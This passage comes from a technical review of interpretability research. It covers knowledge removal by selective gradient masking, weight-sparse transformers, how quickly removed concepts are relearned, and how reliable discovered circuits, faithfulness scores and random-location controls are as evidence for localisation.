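Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to do less damage. Gradient routing blocks gradients at activations, which also changes the updates to earlier layers. Their version, selective gradient masking, calculates all gradients normally and then discards the updates to particular weights. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in every layer for biology, and trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia:

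| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights |
| Labelled as other topics | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The procedure in the second row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so setting them to zero after training does less harm. Most articles on other topics were in the unlabelled group, and some of these articles probably contained biology.

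For any given loss on other topics, the resulting model had a higher loss on biology than models trained on filtered data, even when a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed 5–6% more compute than ordinary training on all the data to reach the same loss on other topics.

In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues measured how much Spanish leaked out of the reserved weights. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. The leaked share fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. If that trend continued, the method would suit large models well, but 64 million parameters is very small.

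These results change what a control at a random location would mean. The researchers chose the reserved weights before training, when no weight had any special connection to biology, so a different choice should have worked as well. Location matters after training because training has put the knowledge in those weights. This method avoids having to find a circuit, but it requires deciding before training what to remove, and it can't help with an existing model.

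### Leaving most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited how many connections a model could have, but didn't assign any knowledge to a location. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still received gradients, so it could become nonzero again later. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

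They trained the models on Python code and used mask learning to find circuits for 20 simple tasks. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where each node is a neuron or channel and each edge is a weight. In the first layer, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type into the output.

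Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a high faithfulness score would be.

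Such small circuits should be easier to edit, but they aren't isolated. The quotation circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections its four main components have to the rest of the network, so disabling these components could affect other behaviour. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have a recognisable function, far more than in ordinary models, but notes that one weight can contribute to several circuits.

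Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce competitive large models. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task. A sparse copy might therefore help find what to edit in an ordinary model, but the evidence so far comes from small models and simple behaviours.

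### How quickly removed knowledge returns

To test whether the biology was really gone, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on an equal mix of biology and other text. They counted the steps until each model predicted biology as well as one trained normally on all the data:

| How biology was kept out or removed | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the finished model to disrupt its representations of biology (RMU) | 50 |
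| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) apparently left much of the knowledge in the model. Selective gradient masking was about as durable as filtering. Part of its small lead over the weaker filter may be due to the masked model's slightly worse general ability. When the researchers compared the masked model with an earlier checkpoint of the filtered model that had the same loss on other topics, the two relearned biology at the same rate in the later stages.

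Gradient routing's advantage was less clear in the earlier study. When all the forest stories had labels, and after Cloud and colleagues corrected for general damage to the model, it resisted retraining on 64 of the stories no better than RMU did. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. In the relearning tests on athletes' sports, too, how well an edit lasted depended on which parts of the model it changed.

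In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied where in a model a removed concept reappears after retraining. They fine-tuned three small models to label names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names, removed the top half and trained the models again on the same task. They scored the labelling with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed names and false ones.

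In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.03 and recovered to 0.92 after two epochs. Neurons that responded to place names after retraining had often responded to related words before. For example, one neuron that initially responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also responded to "Damascus" and "Malaysian" after retraining.

Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved, mostly from the last layer to earlier ones. The recovery in F1 is good evidence that the remaining neurons can take over the task. The evidence for movement between layers is weaker, because the study measures a neuron's importance by its rank among the others, and some neurons will rank highest even in a model that has lost the concept.

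In DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, removing the located neurons lowered F1 only from 0.43 to 0.39, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22. The search had therefore not found the neurons that mattered most to the task in this model. Both edited models eventually scored higher than before the removal.

The original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so recovery in two is not much faster than learning the task the first time. Retraining also taught the models to label place names again, so the experiment shows that a model can relearn a concept after neurons are deleted, but not that the concept would return during training on something else.

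### Edits in a model that keeps changing

Changes in a model's components during training could also undo an edit, though none of these experiments tests this directly. Pythia-160m kept solving IOI after one of its name movers stopped copying names, so disabling that head earlier would probably have had little effect on the later model. Heads that take over a function in normal training might also do so when an edit disables the original head.

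Short fine-tuning may be less likely to undo an edit. After Llama-7B was fine-tuned on arithmetic, its original entity-tracking heads still accounted for most of its entity-tracking performance. An edit to those heads might therefore have kept much of its effect, although it would not have covered the heads that joined the circuit during fine-tuning.

Later training can undo an edit even when it is made directly to the weights. If we set a head's output weights to zero, the head still computes its attention pattern and values, so the output weights still receive gradients. Further training can make them nonzero again unless we freeze them. Freezing keeps the head's output at zero but doesn't stop other heads from learning the same function.

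To test this inference, researchers could disable a located group of heads at one checkpoint, continue training on ordinary text and track both the behaviour and the heads responsible for it. They would need to repeat this with randomly chosen heads, matched so that disabling them initially reduced the behaviour by the same amount. If the behaviour returned equally fast in both cases, localisation would not have made the edit more durable.

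Rewritten facts need a separate test, because losing a new answer is different from relearning a removed concept. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated tasks brought back knowledge that an unlearning method had suppressed. Later training could also reverse a ROME edit if the original answer, "Seattle", is still stored in other layers, but the edit might survive if that training barely changes the edited matrix. A fair test would edit the same facts at several layers, fine-tune the model on unrelated text and check the new answers at regular intervals. It would also track unedited facts that the model knew equally well, since fine-tuning can make a model forget those too.

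## How reliable is a discovered circuit as a guide?

A discovered circuit usually contains components that matter to its task, but many of them matter just as much to other tasks. The components a search finds also depend on the method, the prompts and the unit of analysis. A successful edit doesn't show that the search found the right place, because the best available edit can work equally well at a random location.

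### Consistent components, specific neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests circuits in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easier and harder science questions. For each task, the researchers took 1,000 prompts and used EAP-IG and RelP to find the top 10% of nodes for each prompt. The task's circuit contained every node that was in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons. They measured the effects of ablation on 200 other prompts.

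Their measure of specificity is

specificity gap = accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost when ablating the other five tasks' circuits

If ablating the addition circuit lowers a model's accuracy on addition by 80 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 50 points on average, the gap is 30 points. In the table, reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is ablated than when a random set of the same size is ablated, as a share of normal accuracy.

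| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse across prompts (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (average) | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap (average) | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Reuse of 88.6% means most of a component circuit stays the same from prompt to prompt. This helps with tracking, because a large difference between two checkpoints is less likely to come from the choice of prompts. But a gap of 0.7 points means ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. A component circuit may persist through training because every task depends on it, and an edit that disables it will probably harm other abilities.

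Neuron circuits have the opposite problem. The gap of 29.4 points makes them better targets for an edit, but the shared neurons make up only 3.9% of what the search finds for a typical prompt. A study that follows only the shared neurons could therefore miss most changes in how the model handles individual prompts. The overlap between prompts is still far above chance, since almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 random selections of 10% of the neurons.

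Sparse autoencoder features don't solve this problem. In Gemma 2 2B, they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, although their circuits had about a tenth as many units. On IOI, ablating the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name at least 100,000 times less probable. The researchers conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts. An edit to the shared features would therefore have missed the ones that pick out the name.

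Component circuits have low specificity largely because their units are large. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains 24 nodes. EAP-IG chose MLP blocks for nearly all of these nodes, so the circuits for different tasks could differ only slightly. In the Gemma models, the circuits for IOI and for true-or-false expressions were identical. Ablating most of a model's MLP blocks would also disable almost any ability. If ablating either of two circuits reduces accuracy to nearly zero, the two accuracies will barely differ even if one circuit matters more.

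This also affects the matched random control. Every EAP-IG component circuit in the table's comparison contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, so too few remain outside the circuit to match that number. A control with fewer MLP blocks would probably do less damage, which would make the circuit look more necessary than it is.

### Two search methods, two circuits

The choice of method changed which components were in the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the IOI circuit was 95% MLP blocks with EAP-IG and 81% attention heads with RelP. Edits based on these two circuits would therefore change mostly different parts of the model, even if they targeted the same behaviour.

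The methods measure slightly different things, since EAP-IG averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts, while RelP, as used here, measures its substitute for the gradient only at the corrupted prompt. One of the two circuits may also be poor. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC at equal circuit sizes on a sequence-copying task. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79–99%. They attribute this to EAP-IG ranking edges separately, which can leave a circuit disconnected. EAP-IG did well on the shared benchmark of circuit methods, so its reliability seems to vary with the task and the size of the circuit.

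### Shared components as general-purpose machinery

One reply to the results on specificity is that circuits overlap because models reuse the same components for many tasks. If so, the search has found a real mechanism, even if it isn't specific to one task.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, consisting of 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head behaved as an attention sink. Another attended to whatever the task was about, with 47% of its attention on the names in IOI and 34% on the digits in the addition task. The third divided its attention between the start of the text and the prompt, and often attended to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These patterns fit a general-purpose role, but attention alone doesn't show what a head contributes, and the researchers did not examine the MLP blocks.

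They also split each pair of circuits into shared components and components found in only one circuit, this time including only nodes found for every prompt. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. These components are therefore important, and a researcher could track them separately through training.

Leaving the shared components alone did not reliably limit an edit's effects to one task. Ablating the components that belonged to only one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as it harmed that one. Addition was the only exception, as ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on other tasks.

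Shared components are also weak evidence that two tasks share an algorithm. In an earlier study, Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium's circuits for IOI and for questions about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads, and they took this as a sign of shared computation. The overlap supports that conclusion only if it is larger than the overlap with unrelated tasks.

### Different circuits for one mechanism

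Another reply is that two circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the task fixed and varying only how common the prompts' tokens were in the training data. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target token, ten distracting tokens, and then the first five again. The model then had to produce the target. They ran ACDC in five Pythia models on three samples from each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave them 75 circuits.

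The circuits for different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But even repeated searches within one band produced different edges, so low overlap alone doesn't show that the models copied rare and common tokens in different ways. The edges found for only one band also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core of edges found for most bands achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Swapping activations between prompts from different bands also showed that the models represented the information interchangeably.

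A test like this could miss separate mechanisms if it isn't sensitive enough. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". In six models where ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, the same procedure detected the difference. This makes the result for copying much more convincing, though it doesn't rule out differences between token positions or within a component, which the circuits were too coarse to show.

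The experiment doesn't explain why EAP-IG and RelP disagree, because it varied the tokens and kept the method fixed. A similar test would run only the components that both methods select and measure how much of the task they can do. If they did nearly all of it, the disagreement over the other components would matter little.

For editing, the result suggests repeating the search on new samples and keeping only the edges that most runs select, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, an edit may target edges that another run would have left out.

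### Several mechanisms in one circuit

Conversely, one circuit can combine several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) used EAP-IG to search for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges. They ran the search on addition prompts, prompts about the contents of boxes, or an equal mixture of the two.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
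|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit could do the other task, but the mixed circuit did both at least as well as the separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task would find a faithful circuit and have no reason to suspect that it contained two mechanisms.

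Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with two or three people in an IOI sentence, and tested whether each variant's circuit worked on the others. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Contents of boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
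| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

All nine pairs transferred both ways on copying, which agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues, but only three of 21 pairs did on IOI. The second reply therefore works well for copying, but we can't assume it works for other tasks. Much of the evidence on stability comes from IOI, and if different IOI sentences use partly different mechanisms, a result for one set of templates may not hold for another.

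The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret because one circuit may contain the other. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers may include everything needed to add two. The researchers also counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure. Some failures may therefore be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found with questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

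The overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether they would transfer. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did. Researchers who compare checkpoints therefore need to run each circuit on the other checkpoint's model as well as measure the overlap.

To find hidden mechanisms without knowing the variants in advance, Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which edges scored highest for each, then searched for a circuit in every group. The grouping separated different tasks perfectly. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, but only four of those pairs produced circuits that clearly specialised in different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups did not consistently reveal more structure than random groups. The method can suggest where to look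 for separate mechanisms, but it can't yet show that a task has only one.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers run the test, so a high score doesn't settle whether the circuit is right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* recalculates the score of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, originally 87%. The researchers tried combinations of three changes: ablating edges instead of nodes, using activations from individual corrupted prompts instead of averages, and ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit. Depending on the combination, the same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%. The method closest to the original study's claim, ablating edges while respecting the circuit's token positions, gave a median score well above 100%.

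The score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. In the IOI test, scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even if the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts.

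The choice of ablation also affects which circuit counts as correct. In a tiny transformer built to calculate the proportion of x's among the characters so far, one edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt of the same length. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another such prompt changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero removes the position and breaks the calculation. In an earlier test, three search methods appeared to miss part of the true circuit because the researchers had defined it with zero ablation, while the methods replaced activations with those from other prompts. When the definition and the search used the same kind of ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

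For indirect object identification (IOI), zero ablation finds a circuit that includes the components that make the model predict a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps those components working, so the resulting circuit covers only the choice between names. A researcher who wants to stop the model from choosing the right name needs this narrower circuit, while one who wants to stop it from producing any name needs the zero-ablation circuit.

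Later studies address this problem by checking their results in more than one way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main tests with average activations instead of zeros. The specificity gap with EAP-IG was then 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons, so the contrast between them does not depend on zero ablation. The paper also describes optimal ablation, proposed by Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson, which replaces an activation with the constant that raises the loss least. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected edges during testing, to avoid inflating the circuits' accuracy. These checks make individual results more trustworthy, but we still can't directly compare scores from studies that used different ablations.

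### When random heads work as well

Many researchers test a location by editing it and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. Hase and colleagues objected that a successful edit at one location doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best choice. Wang and Veitch later strengthened this objection in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) by searching for the best possible edit at each location.

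One study started from inference-time intervention, an earlier method for making a model more truthful. The method trains a probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the heads with the most accurate probes. As the model generates text, the method adds a vector to each selected head's output, pointing from the average activation for false answers towards the average for true ones. In Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, this worked much better at 16 selected heads than at 16 random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standard, that would be strong evidence that the selected heads control truthfulness.

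However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edit. At a head where true and false answers look alike, the calculated vector will be mostly noise, so the edit may fail even if a different edit to that head would succeed. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit directly:

change to the residual stream = (a · o) · Σ W_h b_h

Here o contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and the learned vector a sets the strength of the edit. W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream, and b_h is the learned change to that head. Only the chosen heads can have a nonzero b_h. Training raised the probability of truthful answers relative to false ones.

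Applying this edit to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of all heads, but applying it to the same random heads as before often worked just as well. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five matched the full training, though none of the five had an accurate probe. The edit therefore doesn't need to find one particular head to make this model answer truthfully.

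The edits are not fully local, because their strength depends on the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit at a random head may therefore use information from a head that the probes selected. Testing the edits with a fixed strength, which Wang and Veitch mention as an alternative, would show how much this matters. The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of given answers instead of judging generated text.

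This is only one behaviour in one model, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't prove the localisation right. Localisation may still help with removing a behaviour, since random locations have generally done worse at that than in fine-tuning.

### Controls for a claim about localisation

An edit may be useful even if its location is arbitrary. To claim that the circuit search contributed to the result, researchers need four comparisons:

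| Comparison | Explanation it tests | What makes it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Random components | Any part of the model would have worked | The same number, type and depth of components, with the edit optimised separately for each set |
| Unrestricted tuning | The training data produced the improvement | The same data, with its own choice of learning rate |
| Other tasks' circuits | The circuit contains general-purpose components | The same search method and circuit size |
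| Held-out prompts | The circuit or edit fits only the prompts used to find it | New wording and new variants of the task, as well as new names or numbers |

A single random set isn't enough. If 5 in 24 heads work as well as full training, a researcher who tries one random head has a 79% chance of picking one that doesn't, and might wrongly conclude that the located head is special. With ten random heads, the chance that none of them works as well falls to about 10%. Where the circuit contains most of the components of one type, as with the MLP blocks above, a matched control requires smaller units or a smaller circuit.

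Comparing a restricted edit with unrestricted tuning tests whether the restriction helps at all, which the random control does not test. For repairing maths errors, unrestricted tuning worked about as well as training with a mask. A restricted edit could still be worthwhile if it did less damage elsewhere, but then it should also do less damage than an edit to a random set of the same size.

Ablating other tasks' circuits is most informative when the edit leaves some performance intact, because two edits that both destroy performance look equally specific. Researchers also need to check for self-repair, in which other components compensate for the ablated ones, when an ablation seems to have no effect.

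Researchers should not use the held-out prompts to choose the circuit, its size or the training settings. If they run several searches and report the circuit that scores best on those prompts, some of its lead over the random control will come from that selection. Giving the random control the same number of attempts would make the comparison fairer, but the final scores for both should still come from prompts that were not used to select either.
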